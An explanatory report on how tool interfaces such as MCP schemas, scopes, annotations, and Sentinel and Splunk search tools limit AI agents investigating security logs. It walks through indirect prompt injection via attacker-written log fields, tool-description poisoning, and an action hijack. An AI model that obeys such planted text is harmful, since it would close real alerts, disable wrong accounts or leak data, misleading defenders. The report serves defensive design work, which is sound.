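# Tool interfaces that constrain AI agents in security investigations

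## How an AI agent investigates an incident, and why its evidence cannot be trusted

AI agents for security investigation are language models that examine alerts from an organisation's security systems. The model picks a tool, such as a log search, reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes the task. Large vendors already sell such agents. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* reports Google's own June 2026 count of more than 5 million alerts investigated. These agents get much of their evidence from logs. The attacker under investigation wrote part of those logs and can use them to address the model. Two families of defence try to deal with this, one by limiting what the agent can ask for or do through its tools, and the other by keeping log data apart from the instructions the model follows.

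### From alert to response

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides the team's work into detection, analysis and response. Detection is mostly automatic. Firewalls, intrusion detection systems and operating systems raise alerts when activity matches a known attack or departs from the usual pattern. Analysis starts with triage, which means deciding whether an alert is harmless, suspicious or a real attack. Junior analysts do most of the triage and pass the harder cases to senior colleagues. During triage, analysts correlate the alert with other records of the same machine, account or network address, usually in a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects the organisation's security logs and makes them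 searchable. Response means containing the attack, removing the attacker and restoring what the attack damaged.

In a hypothetical incident, a firewall raises an alert at 02:14 about a company's public web server, because someone is sending requests that try to read files outside the website's folder. At 02:31 the account "jsmith" signs in to the company's network from an address it has never used before. The two events may be part of one attack, or they may be a routine internet scan and an employee signing in on holiday. An analyst would search the web log for other requests from the scanning address, check whether any succeeded, look up jsmith's sign-in history and compare the times. If someone appears to have stolen the password, the analyst would disable the account.

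Commercial agents follow much the same steps. The agent in Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* waits five minutes by default so that late events can arrive, then makes a first assessment. If the alert looks low-risk, the agent ends the investigation. Otherwise it checks file fingerprints, addresses and domains against threat-intelligence databases, searches for related network traffic, reconstructs which process started which, and plans further searches based on what it has found. After about a minute on average, it gives a verdict of true or false positive, a level of confidence and an explanation.

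### The agent loop

The model at the centre of all this produces only text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a tool call, which is a structured request consisting of a tool name and arguments, and ordinary software carries the request out. For the jsmith incident the loop would run like this:

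1. The application sends the model the task, the alert and a list of the available tools. With each tool comes a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields and values that the tool accepts.
2. The model replies with a tool call, for instance a request to search sign-ins for the account "jsmith" over the past day.
3. The application takes the name and arguments out of the reply, runs the search against the SIEM and collects the matching rows.
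4. The application sends the model the original task, the model's own earlier reply and the new rows, all together.
5. The model proposes another call, in which case the application repeats the third and fourth steps, or it writes its conclusion and the loop ends.

The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, checks the calls and records what happened. It is the natural place to enforce a limit, because even a well-formed request to disable jsmith's account does nothing unless the harness offers such a tool and runs the call. A designer can leave the tool out, have the harness reject arguments outside the schema, or have it hold the call until a person approves. These checks work the same way whether the model reasoned well, made a mistake or was tricked.

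Who runs a tool determines where its calls can be checked. Anthropic's own servers run a few tools, including web search and code execution, and the customer's application usually receives those calls only after they have finished. When an application uses tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools on separate servers, calls can also be checked at the server.

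Because the application resends the history on every turn, a log line from the first search is normally still in the model's input when it chooses its tenth action.

### Who writes the log

For each request, a typical web server records the time, the sender's network address, the requested web address, a response code and the browser identifier, a short text in which the visitor's browser names itself. The server supplies the time and the response code, but it copies the requested address and the browser identifier from the request, where the sender can write almost anything. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists other fields that an attacker can fill in: the contents of submitted forms, email headers, the domain names that a machine looks up through DNS (the internet's directory of names), and the usernames that people try at a login prompt, whether or not such accounts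 exist. The paper assumes an attacker who has no password or access to the internal network and can only send traffic to public services. Triage agents read records that contain these fields. Google Cloud's agent, for example, automatically investigates alerts with events from remote-login, DNS and web-firewall logs.

Pandey and Bhujang argue that logs differ from web pages, the better-known carrier of hostile text. An attacker who wants to mislead a browsing assistant has to publish a page and get the assistant to visit it, whereas a server routinely records the attacker's request in its logs. A single request can carry both the attack and the text meant to excuse it. The defender also cannot simply discard suspicious entries, because they are the evidence.

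Attackers forged log entries before language models existed. The SEI, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, describes attackers who put a line break into a logged value so that one entry looks like two and misleads an auditor. A Python guide from OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, gives an example in which the second half of an attempted username appears in the log as a separate failed login by the administrator. To prevent this, the program accepts only permitted characters in usernames and writes any line break in a harmless, visible form. This works because a specific character ends each line in a log file. But text aimed at a language model can work with ordinary words alone, which pass through a filter that strips control characters.

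LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes three demonstrations from 2025 in which a security consultant at the firm hid instructions to AI models in three kinds of log. He first put them in the browser identifier of a web request, and the model's summary gave a false source address. Instructions in an attempted username in a remote-login log had the same effect on a different model. The third demonstration used a failed Windows sign-in. The documentation he found limited usernames to 20 characters, but the event log kept all 240 characters he submitted, 120 in the username and 120 in the domain field. This text led a third model to attribute the failed sign-in to an unrelated payroll workstation, which could send an analyst to the wrong machine while the real attack continued elsewhere.

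In all three cases, the log still held the true address in a field that the sender had not written. The planted text was in a different field, but it made the model misreport the address. Someone who read only the summary would have had no reason to doubt it, though comparing it with the original record would have exposed the change.

These demonstrations show only that the attack can work. The consultant used one log entry per test and two sentences of instructions, and he did not name the models or say how many attempts failed. Pandey and Bhujang counted failures and found success rates from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the kind of text and the task. It is harder to establish how often real attackers try this. In slides for Black Hat Asia 2026, a security conference, Nakajima mentions observed injections against AI-based analysis and then asks whether the threat is realistic for working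 investigators.

In the invented incident, one of the requests that set off the 02:14 alert has a browser identifier several sentences long. The text is written to look like a note from the company's security team to the AI that reviews the logs. It describes the scan and jsmith's sign-in as parts of an approved test, to make the alert look safe to close, and includes a request for the AI to disable the account of the engineer on call that night.

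### Instructions and data in one stream

Text of this kind is called an indirect prompt injection. An attacker plants it in data that a model will read and words it so that the model will treat it as an instruction or a trusted statement. The name recalls SQL injection, an old attack on databases, though the comparison is useful mainly for showing how the two differ. A program is vulnerable to SQL injection if it looks up a username by pasting it into the text of a database command. A visitor can then type a quotation mark, which ends the name early, followed by commands that the database will execute. Parametrised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a fixed command containing a placeholder and supplies the username separately as the placeholder's value. The database never interprets that value as part of the command, whatever characters it contains.

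A language model does not separate instructions from data. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and that text includes the task, the alert and the search results. An application can put labels around the log data, and a developer can train the model to prioritise instructions over anything in the data. David C accepts that such measures make an attack harder, but the labels are also tokens, and the training only changes how likely the model is to follow an injected instruction. He thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection in the way that parametrised queries can eliminate SQL injection.

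That is an unproven judgement about present-day architectures. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also traces the problem to the merging of different sources into a single stream, in which the model cannot reliably tell where a sentence came from or what authority it carries. But the survey cites David C for the claim that the weakness may be permanent, so the two works should not count as independent support for it.

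David C prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, a privileged component that someone without its privileges can trick into misusing them. Deterministic software should therefore limit what the system can do, on the assumption that some injections will get through. He also cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The rule suits an email assistant well but an investigating agent poorly, because the agent's job is to read text written by anonymous attackers. A usable design has to relax the rule somewhere, because applying it literally to the 02:14 alert would leave the agent with a stranger's privileges as soon as it opened the web log, and it could no longer search jsmith's sign-ins.

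### Action hijack and verdict manipulation

The planted note in the invented incident attempts two kinds of attack. The request to disable the engineer's account is an action hijack, an injection that makes the agent carry out an action the attacker chose. The story about an approved test is verdict manipulation, which changes the agent's conclusion without any unauthorised action. Recent taxonomies make a similar distinction under other names. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) treats "tool-selection manipulation" and "content-only manipulation" as separate variants of an attack, and *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) distinguishes unauthorised tool calls from attacks that control the agent's final response without an extra call.

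At the DEF CON conference in August 2026, researchers at the security company Tenet demonstrated an action hijack that starts from a log, SC Media reported. They sent a web request that they knew a Cloudflare firewall would block and record. The request's browser identifier contained text made to look like the output of a security scanner. When a user asked a coding agent to review and fix errors, the agent read the log entry and tried to resolve the supposed finding by making harmful changes to the firewall's settings, which it had write access to. Without that access, the text could at worst have led the agent to make a bad recommendation.

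An attacker can benefit from verdict manipulation even when the model has no tools, as in Pandey and Bhujang's experiments. The attacker gains if the model labels an attack harmless, leaves it out of a summary or advises that no action is necessary. In some products the verdict also has direct effects. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent resolves an alert by itself when it judges the alert a false positive, and leaves the incident open for an analyst when it judges the threat real. Microsoft recommends least privilege, which means granting only the access that the task needs, and the agent's required permissions let it read various kinds of security data and manage alerts. This sensible restriction prevents the agent from disabling accounts, but a wrong verdict can still close a real alert. The agent records its reasoning, but an analyst has to reopen an alert already marked as resolved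 to check it. Google Cloud's *Agentic defense with Google Security Operations* gives an assurance that analysts keep control of critical, high-impact actions, but closing an alert hardly looks like such an action, even though the alert may be the only sign of an intrusion.

Some attacks fall in between, leading the agent to call the right tool with a wrong value. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a banking agent whose user wants to repay a colleague half the cost of a dinner. A planted "correction" inflates the bill, so the agent pays the right person the wrong amount. Schema validation would not catch the error, because the inflated amount is a valid number. Similarly, an agent investigating a security incident might rightly decide to disable a compromised account but, misled by a log entry, disable the wrong one.

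An attacker can also mislead the agent without giving it instructions. Xu and colleagues describe evidence manipulation, in which false or selective observations distort the agent's beliefs while it faithfully follows its orders. *AgentSafeEvo* classifies such misinformation separately from prompt injection, but in a log the difference is small. The planted note can leave out any request to the AI and state only that the security team is running a test tonight, and a model that treats this as true will reach the same wrong verdict.

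Defences work better against some of these attacks than others. If the harness offers no tool for disabling accounts, the second half of the planted note can achieve nothing, however persuasive it is. The first half is just as effective as before, because an agent that searches only where it should and calls only permitted tools can still conclude that the scan was a test. Keeping data apart from instructions should make both halves less likely to work, but it helps least against a false statement that looks like ordinary evidence, because the agent's job is to weigh evidence. David C advises reducing both the likelihood and the impact of an attack. For any agent that reads an attacker's logs, that means asking what makes the attacker less likely to fool it and what it can still do once fooled.

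## The Model Context Protocol: what a standard tool interface fixes and leaves open

Even an agent that believes the planted note can do only what its tools allow. Agents increasingly reach those tools through MCP, which lets a developer write a tool once and offer it to any AI application that supports the protocol. Anthropic created MCP, and the first specification dates from November 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) says the current specification, dated 28 July 2026, is the fifth. It also reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software development kits, a fourfold increase this year.

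MCP has three roles. The host is the AI application, here the company's investigation agent with its harness. A server is a separate program that offers tools and runs them, for example by searching the SIEM. The client is the component of the host that turns the model's tool calls into MCP messages, sends them to a server and receives the replies. The host starts a local server as a subprocess and exchanges text with it over standard input and output. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, calls this arrangement by its usual name, stdio. Clients reach remote servers over HTTP.

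### One search, from tool list to result

For the jsmith incident, the client first sends a `tools/list` message. The server answers with a definition of each tool: a name, a description in ordinary language, an input schema and sometimes an output schema. Suppose that one of the tools is `search_signins`, with this input schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "account": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[a-z][a-z0-9]{1,19}$" },
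    "hours_back": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 168 },
    "outcome": { "type": "string", "enum": ["success", "failure", "any"] }
  },
  "required": ["account", "hours_back"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The notation is JSON Schema, a general standard for describing data. The first line means the arguments arrive as a set of named fields. The `account` field must be a string, and its pattern allows a lowercase letter followed by one to nineteen lowercase letters or digits. The marks `^` and `$` tie the pattern to the beginning and end of the value. Without them, any text containing an acceptable username would pass. The `hours_back` field must be a whole number from 1 to 168, so a single search can cover at most a week. The `outcome` field takes one of three listed values. A call must include the first two fields and may omit the third.

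The last line disallows any field that the schema does not define. Designers can easily forget it because JSON Schema allows unknown fields by default. The *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026) recommends this line even for a tool that takes no arguments, because the shorter form of that tool's schema would accept any arguments.

The model asks for jsmith's sign-ins over the past day. The client sends a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and these arguments, which pass:

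```json
{ "account": "jsmith", "hours_back": 24, "outcome": "any" }
```

These two sets of arguments fail:

```json
{ "account": "*", "hours_back": 24 }
```

```json
{ "account": "jsmith", "hours_back": 24, "disable_after": true }
```

The asterisk does not fit the username pattern. In many query languages it means "everything", so without the pattern this call might have returned the sign-ins of the whole company. The other call contains a field not defined in the schema. Without the schema's last line, the call would have been valid, and the outcome would have depended on the server's code. Most servers would probably ignore the extra field, but one that forwards all its arguments to an account-management system might act on it.

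The protocol provides two ways to report a failure. Protocol errors cover requests that are themselves invalid, such as a call to a tool that does not exist. Tool execution errors cover, among other things, arguments that fail validation, and clients should pass these errors to the model so that it can correct the call and retry. The first specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), listed invalid arguments as protocol errors, but by the revision of Model Context Protocol (2025), failed validation had become a tool execution error. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the resulting practice as treating the schema as a contract at the edge of the system, where arguments are checked after the model writes them and a named failure is returned so that the model can repair the call. Some model-serving software can also apply the schema while the model is writing, which prevents certain malformed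 calls.

When the arguments pass, the server inserts the username into a query that its developer wrote in advance and runs it against the SIEM. This is again a parametrised query, this time between the model and the database, but no comparable safeguard protects the model from the data the database returns.

### Who has to check what

In the specification, MUST in capitals marks a requirement, and SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may depart from for a good reason. The duties most relevant to an investigating agent divide as follows.

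| | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Validate all tool inputs; control access; limit the rate of calls; sanitise outputs; return structured results that match any output schema it declares | When refusing a call for lack of permission, name the permission that the call needs |
| Client | Treat labels on tools as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server | Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations; show the user a call's inputs before sending it; validate results before the model reads them; set timeouts; log the calls |

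The specification requires the server to check its inputs but only recommends that the client check what it passes to the model. That division would be sensible for most software, since the server holds the valuable data, but for an investigating agent much of the danger lies in what the server returns. The specification does require servers to sanitise their outputs, but it gives no method. A log server could escape control characters or cut overlong fields, but removing the hostile text would remove evidence.

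The Model Context Protocol specification also recommends, rather than requires, that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and it leaves the form of interaction to the developer. An agent that works through alerts overnight with nobody watching can therefore still conform to the specification.

A client can read the schema that a server publishes but cannot see whether the server's code enforces it. In one forensic demonstration, a server ignored wrong arguments instead of rejecting them. The harness can guard against this by validating each call against the published schema before sending it. This duplicates work the server should do, but it takes little effort, and the company controls the harness even when someone else wrote the server.

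In July, the protocol began allowing tool schemas to use every keyword in the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema, including conditions. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists this as a change from the November 2025 revision. With a condition, the company could permit a search across all accounts only if it covers no more than one hour. Before the change, such a rule often went in the tool's description, where the model might overlook it, or in the server's own code.

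Schemas with conditions also take more computation to check, and a hostile server could send one complex enough to stall the client. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) therefore recommends limits on depth and checking time. It also forbids software from automatically fetching parts of a schema from a network address. If a missing part makes validation fail, the software should reject the schema instead of treating it as permissive.

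### Valid calls that do harm

Suppose the company gives its agent a second tool, `disable_account`, which takes one username of the same pattern. A call that names jsmith passes validation, and so does one that names the engineer on duty, because both usernames have the right form and the schema includes no reason for disabling either account. The banking agent that paid the right colleague the wrong amount failed in the same way.

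A server can check more than the form of a request. Before disabling an account, it could look up whether that account took part in the incident, and refuse if it did not. The protocol lets the server report such a refusal as a "business logic" error, one of the tool execution errors, but the developer has to write the rule. That rule would need to rely on fields that the company's own systems filled in, such as the account column of a successful sign-in. If the server just searched the incident's records for the engineer's username, it might find the name in the planted note.

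A search can also do harm if it covers the wrong period or account. If the model concludes from the note that the "test" began at 02:00, it may set `hours_back` to 1 and miss that someone first tried jsmith's password the previous afternoon. The schema allows both 1 and 24. A minimum of 24 would prevent this mistake but produce longer results, and no minimum would help if the model searched the wrong account.

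Whoever writes a tool's schema decides how much it restricts the model. One of the specification's examples is a tool called `execute_sql`, whose `query` field accepts any string. A model that calls it can write any query, limited only by the permissions of the database account behind the tool. The protocol treats `execute_sql` and `search_signins` alike, and MCP products for searching security logs include both kinds of tool.

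### Hostile text in a well-formed result

After the sign-ins, the agent searches the web log for the requests that set off the first alert. The server returns structured content, meaning data in named fields. One row might look like this, with a placeholder where the planted note would stand:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-07T02:14:09Z",
  "source_address": "203.0.113.40",
  "status": 404,
  "browser_identifier": "[several sentences addressed to the AI reviewer]"
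}
```

An output schema can require a valid timestamp, a numeric address and a status code between 100 and 599. It can require little more than a string for the browser identifier, because real browsers identify themselves in many different ways, so a row with the note in that field is still valid. A schema is therefore weakest on the fields that an attacker controls, since the visitor writes the browser identifier, while the company's server produces the other three fields or takes them from the connection.

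A length limit would help a little, by cutting off a rambling note but not instructions as short as those in LevelBlue's failed sign-in. The server could instead replace the identifier with a category such as "common browser", "known scanner" or "other". The model would then read only words that the company had chosen, so no injection could get through. An analyst might still want the original text, because an unusual identifier can link two attacks to the same tool.

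Structured results also tend to reach the model as ordinary text. The specification recommends that a server also return the same data as a block of text, for compatibility with older clients. In either form, David C's point about labels applies to the field names and quotation marks too.

### Read-only as a label

A tool definition can include annotations, which are optional labels for how the tool behaves. A Model Context Protocol blog post (16 March 2026) explains the four that bear on risk. `readOnlyHint` means that the tool changes nothing, and `destructiveHint` means that its changes may destroy something. `idempotentHint` means that a client can safely call the tool again with the same arguments, and `openWorldHint` means that the tool deals with outside parties. If the server supplies no annotations, the client should assume that the tool makes changes, may destroy something, may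 not be safe to repeat and deals with outside parties. According to the post, many servers supply none, and clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

All four annotations are hints. The protocol doesn't stop a server from marking a tool as read-only when the tool deletes files. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a label it cannot trust. The compromise was that clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. A company that runs its own SIEM server can reasonably let `readOnlyHint` decide which calls need approval, because it can inspect the code. If the server belongs to a stranger, the label is informative at best. For firm guarantees, the post points to network controls and sandboxing.

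For `search_signins`, the firm guarantee would be a SIEM account that can read but not write. That restriction would prevent writes to the SIEM even if the label were wrong, the server had a bug, or the model acted on false information.

`openWorldHint` fits log searches badly. The post advises server authors to set it to false for tools whose domain is closed, and a developer could well consider the company's own log database closed, even though it is full of text that strangers wrote. A client that scrutinises only the output of open-world tools would then let the planted note through unchecked. The post does warn that the meaning of "external" depends on the deployment, and five proposals for new labels were open when it appeared. It also discusses a possible label for tools that see untrusted data. After a call to such a tool, the client would treat the session as tainted and apply stricter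 approval rules to further actions. An investigating agent would taint its session with its first search, so in practice the company would have to use the stricter rules for the whole investigation.

The same post cites Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination that makes data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent that investigates incidents needs the first two. The outside channel is the easiest for a designer to withhold, but a label on one tool doesn't show whether another tool in the session provides it.

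### What authorization covers

Authorization determines which clients may use a server, and with which permissions. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. A server that offers it over HTTP should follow OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program act for a user at another service without holding the user's password. The client obtains an access token and sends it with every request. The server must check that the token names that server as its intended recipient, and must not pass the token to another system. Otherwise, a careless or hostile server could reuse a token meant for the SIEM.

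Tokens carry scopes, which are named permissions. The company might issue its agent a token with a scope for reading sign-ins and none for changing accounts. The server may then leave `disable_account` out of the tool list, and if a call names the tool anyway, the server should refuse it and state which scope is missing. A client acting for a user should then try to obtain a broader token, while one acting on its own behalf may either try or give up. Giving up is safer for an unattended agent that has just read text written by an attacker.

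The specification advises local servers, which communicate over stdio, to take their credentials from the environment, meaning the settings of the machine or process in which they run. If an analyst starts the agent from a terminal that holds an administrator's key, the server may be able to use that key. The company then has to restrict the key's permissions, because MCP's scopes don't apply to it.

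OAuth establishes on whose behalf a client acts, but it does not check who wrote the text that led to a call. If the planted note causes the model to request that an account be disabled, the request carries the agent's own valid token and falls within its scope. This is a clear case of the confused deputy problem, since the server treats the request as authorised even though an attacker prompted it.

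### What the July revision changed

Until July, a client and server began with a handshake, and a remote server could then tie later requests to a session. The Model Context Protocol release post (2026) announced the removal of both the handshake and the session. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it. The changes were mainly meant to make large services easier to run, but some also affect security.

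Requests over HTTP must now carry the method and the tool name in their headers, the short lines that precede a message's content. A gateway between the agent and the servers can therefore block every call to `disable_account` without reading the message body. Blocking calls by what they would do is harder. A server can also ask clients to copy selected arguments into headers, so the gateway could apply rules based on an account's region, for example. The specification advises against copying passwords or personal data this way. The names that clients and servers give for themselves remain unverified, so software should not base security decisions on them.

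The revision also tightened authorization. If a response includes the authorization server's identity, clients must now check it. They also must not reuse credentials issued by one authorization server with another. Both rules make it harder to trick a client into giving its access to the wrong party, but neither protects an agent from malicious text in a log line it reads.

With sessions gone, a server that needs to remember something between calls can return a handle, an identifier that the model includes in later calls. A tool for opening a case might return `case_4821`, and the tool for adding evidence would then require that value. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) argues that anyone who can read or insert text in the conversation can exploit such a handle. The specification's guidance addresses much of this by describing a handle as a name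 and advising servers to check the caller's authorization on every call, which makes a stolen handle useless to an outsider. However, the advice is not binding, and on a server without authentication the handle does work as a credential. Kale cites a scan by the security company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet in late April. The protocol does not require authentication by default, but the count alone does not show how many of these services were open to anyone.

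The authorization check only partly solves the problem, because a planted note might contain the handle of another case that the agent is allowed to access. If the model uses that handle, the server will accept the call and file the evidence in the wrong case.

### Tool descriptions that mislead

Hostile text can come from the server as well as the log, through the description that the model reads to decide when and how to use a tool. In June 2026, Microsoft's Incident Response team explained how such an attack proceeds against a finance department.

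The department's agent answers questions about supplier invoices. It can access the company's list of approved suppliers, Outlook and an outside company's MCP server that checks bank details. The service owner approved that server without a separate security review. Later a developer updates the server, changing the tool's description but not its name or visible summary. The new description contains hidden instructions to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them and attach the summary to the next bank-details check, supposedly to help detect fraud. If the company's configuration does not require fresh approval for a changed description, the instructions take effect at once. When an analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent summarises the invoices and sends the summary with the check. The server returns a plausible answer and forwards the summary to the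 attacker.

Every step in this sequence is permitted. The tool is on the approved list, the agent reads the invoices with the analyst's own permissions, and the data goes to a server the company already allowed. Microsoft presents the case as a pattern, names no affected organisation and gives no success rate. It traces the technique to an April 2025 disclosure by Invariant Labs and reports seeing it used in 2026 against a growing range of business agents.

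Input validation would not have helped here, because the server publishes the schema. Rejecting unknown fields would normally block the invoice summary, which is sent as an extra argument, but whoever poisons the description can also add a field for the summary to the schema. The schema protects the server from malformed client requests, so to protect itself from the server, the client needs its own reviewed copy of the definition and has to stop when the published version differs.

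Microsoft recommends reviewing changes to a tool's description as carefully as changes to the agent's standing instructions, enabling only the tools an agent needs, and requiring a person's approval for high-impact actions. It also recommends using its own products to scan descriptions for injected commands and inspect the data in outgoing calls. The advice is sound despite the commercial interest, though a scanner that looks for commands may miss a description that only states a false requirement.

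The attacker behind the 02:14 scan could not have done this, because sending web requests doesn't let anyone change a tool's description. But the same company might use an outside MCP server to look up the reputation of suspicious addresses. Whoever controlled that server could give the agent instructions through its tool descriptions before the agent read any log entries.

### The dispute over launching local servers

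In April 2026 the security company OX Security published a finding about a still earlier step, when the host starts a local server. The host does this by running a command from its configuration, made up of a program name and arguments. If an attacker can supply that command, the host runs whatever the attacker chooses. No schema applies at this point because no tool call has happened yet.

OX Security's researchers came across the problem in GPT Researcher, an application that let users configure their own local MCP server. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, the researchers found that any operating-system command entered in that configuration would run on the machine hosting the application, even if no MCP server started and the user received an error. They traced the behaviour to Anthropic's software development kits for the protocol.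 They report running commands on six live services of companies with paying customers, making more than 30 disclosures, and obtaining 10 entries rated high or critical in the public register of vulnerabilities. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls the behaviour an architectural decision rather than a coding error, and puts the exposure at more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers.

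Anthropic rejected the description, telling OX that it did not consider this a valid vulnerability because the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". LangChain, whose connecting software GPT Researcher used, also regarded the behaviour as expected. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio adapters, and left the developers who use them responsible for securing code. OX replied that developers are not security engineers, and that tens of thousands of them could not each be expected to find and fix the same weakness. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that sides firmly with OX, lists the changes the researchers had asked for, including a list of permitted commands and a switch that developers would have to set before using changeable arguments.

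Anthropic and OX largely agree about what the software does. A host has to run a command to start a local program, so it needs that ability to use stdio servers. Anthropic's answer is reasonable for a desktop application whose owner approves a change to a configuration file. It fits GPT Researcher poorly, because there a remote user entered a command that ran on somebody else's machine. Smimite, whose team audited its own MCP server in response, reads the advisory as a finding about clients that accept launch settings from untrusted sources, which is narrower than its headline. On that reading, 200,000 servers is an upper limit on exposure, and far fewer may be open to attack. OX still has a fair point that a safer default in the shared kits would have protected applications whose developers never considered the risk.

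A company running an investigation agent can avoid most of the problem by storing the launch commands in a file that neither the model nor any web form can change. Giving the agent a general file-editing tool removes that protection, and a log entry could then in principle cause a command to run on the investigator's machine.

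## Searching security logs through MCP: free queries and narrow tools

Once the log server is running, an agent that has been fooled can read whatever its search tools can reach. With a free query tool, the model writes the whole search in the database's query language, as in the MCP specification's `execute_sql` example. With a narrow tool such as `search_signins`, a developer writes the search in advance and the model only fills in a few values. Microsoft and Splunk, two large SIEM vendors, offer both kinds through their MCP servers.

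### What the Microsoft and Splunk servers offer

The MCP server for Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, groups its tools into collections, including a data exploration collection for searching Sentinel's data lake, a large store of security logs. A model that doesn't know where the company records sign-ins can call `search_tables` with a few keywords to get the matching tables and their columns. It can then write a search in Kusto Query Language (KQL) and pass it to `query_lake`, which returns the raw rows. Microsoft says `query_lake` is for focused retrieval, not bulk export, but its description of the tool gives no maximum number of rows or days.

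The same collection includes narrow tools, such as `analyze_user_entity`, which takes a user and a time range of up to seven days and returns a verdict on that user. Another AI system produces the verdict from the user's sign-in patterns and other activity, so the investigating agent receives a conclusion instead of the records behind it. Narrow arguments do not protect that second system from hostile text in the activity it reads. Microsoft suggests adding a line to the prompt asking the client's model to show the result exactly as returned, which makes the model less likely to alter the result but cannot prevent it from doing so.

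A second collection, for triage, has 27 tools, all read-only. Most of them look up one thing, such as an incident, a file, or the accounts that signed in to a device. `FindDefenderMachineByIp`, for example, takes an internal network address and a time, and searches only the 15 minutes before and after. But the collection also includes `RunAdvancedHuntingQuery`, which accepts a KQL query over the tables of Defender, Microsoft's product family for protecting devices and accounts. An agent that has this tool can get around the limits of many of the others.

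Splunk's main search tool, `splunk_run_query`, takes a query in Splunk's Search Processing Language (SPL). Splunk's *MCP Server tools* also lists tools that look up indexes (Splunk's named stores of log data), users and saved searches, and tools that use Splunk's AI assistant to write or explain SPL. Radidiya's *Splunk MCP Server 2.0* describes five new tools that read alerts without changing them, including one that shows whether an alert has stopped firing because someone suppressed it.

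| | Microsoft Sentinel | Splunk |
|---|---|---|
| Free queries | KQL, through `query_lake` and `RunAdvancedHuntingQuery` | SPL, through `splunk_run_query` |
| Narrow tools | Lookups of incidents, alerts, files, devices and users | Lookups of indexes, users and alerts; saved searches; tools the customer defines |
| Whose permissions apply | A person or service identity with a security role | The user who makes the call |
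| Limits on free queries | No row or day limit in the description of `query_lake` | One minute and 1,000 events; no limit on how far back |
| Changes to systems | None through the tools in these two collections | None through the alert tools; free queries depend on a list of permitted commands |

Splunk runs each tool as the user who called it. Radidiya presents this as an advantage, because an agent working for an analyst sees exactly what the analyst sees and the company doesn't have to maintain a second set of permissions. But it also sets up the confused deputy problem, because the agent might follow a strange instruction in a log that an analyst with the same access would probably ignore.

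The company can give the agent less access. Splunk administrators can map roles to individual tools, and a role can't see or call a tool it isn't mapped to. The agent's role could cover the sign-in and web indexes but leave out `splunk_get_user_list`, which returns every user's roles and account status. An investigation like jsmith's rarely needs that list, and it would be useful to an attacker. Sentinel accepts service identities, which are accounts for software, and the Security Reader role is enough to use its tools, so an agent there doesn't need to use an administrator's account.

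The other limits restrict an agent less than they seem to. Splunk's *Connecting to the MCP Server and settings* describes a default number of rows that administrators can set, but it applies only when the caller doesn't ask for a specific number. Splunk sets no rate limit by default, according to its *MCP Server rate limiting*. Microsoft's connector for the Sentinel server allows 100 calls a minute on each connection. That limit may protect the service from overload, but it would hardly slow down an agent that was reading the wrong people's data.

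Splunk's audit index marks searches that arrive through the MCP server, so analysts can query them after an incident to find out what their company's agent searched for.

### Queries that write, send or fetch

A tool that forwards any query to a database can change data as well as read it. In SQL, the most common database language, `SELECT` reads rows and `DELETE` removes them, and the tool will forward either. Making it read-only requires a database account without write permission, a filter on the commands in the query, or preferably both.

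SPL is mainly a language for searching, but it also has commands with side effects. Splunk's *Commands that trigger SPL safeguards* classifies 14 commands as risky because misuse can create a security risk or lose data:

- `collect`, `mcollect`, `meventcollect` and `tscollect`, which store search results for later use
- `outputcsv`, `outputlookup` and `dump`, which write results to files or lookup tables
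- `delete`, which makes events unsearchable
- `sendemail` and `sendalert`, which send an email or trigger an alert action
- `run`, `script` and `runshellscript`, which start scripts
- `map`, which runs another search for each result

It adds `fit`, a machine-learning command from a separate toolkit.

Whoever wrote the planted note could exploit several of these commands. An agent that can run `sendemail` can send data outside the company, which completes Willison's lethal trifecta, even if the company gave it no email tool. `outputlookup` can change a reference table that other searches rely on. If the table lists trusted addresses, adding the attacker's address could hide later attacks from every search that uses the list.

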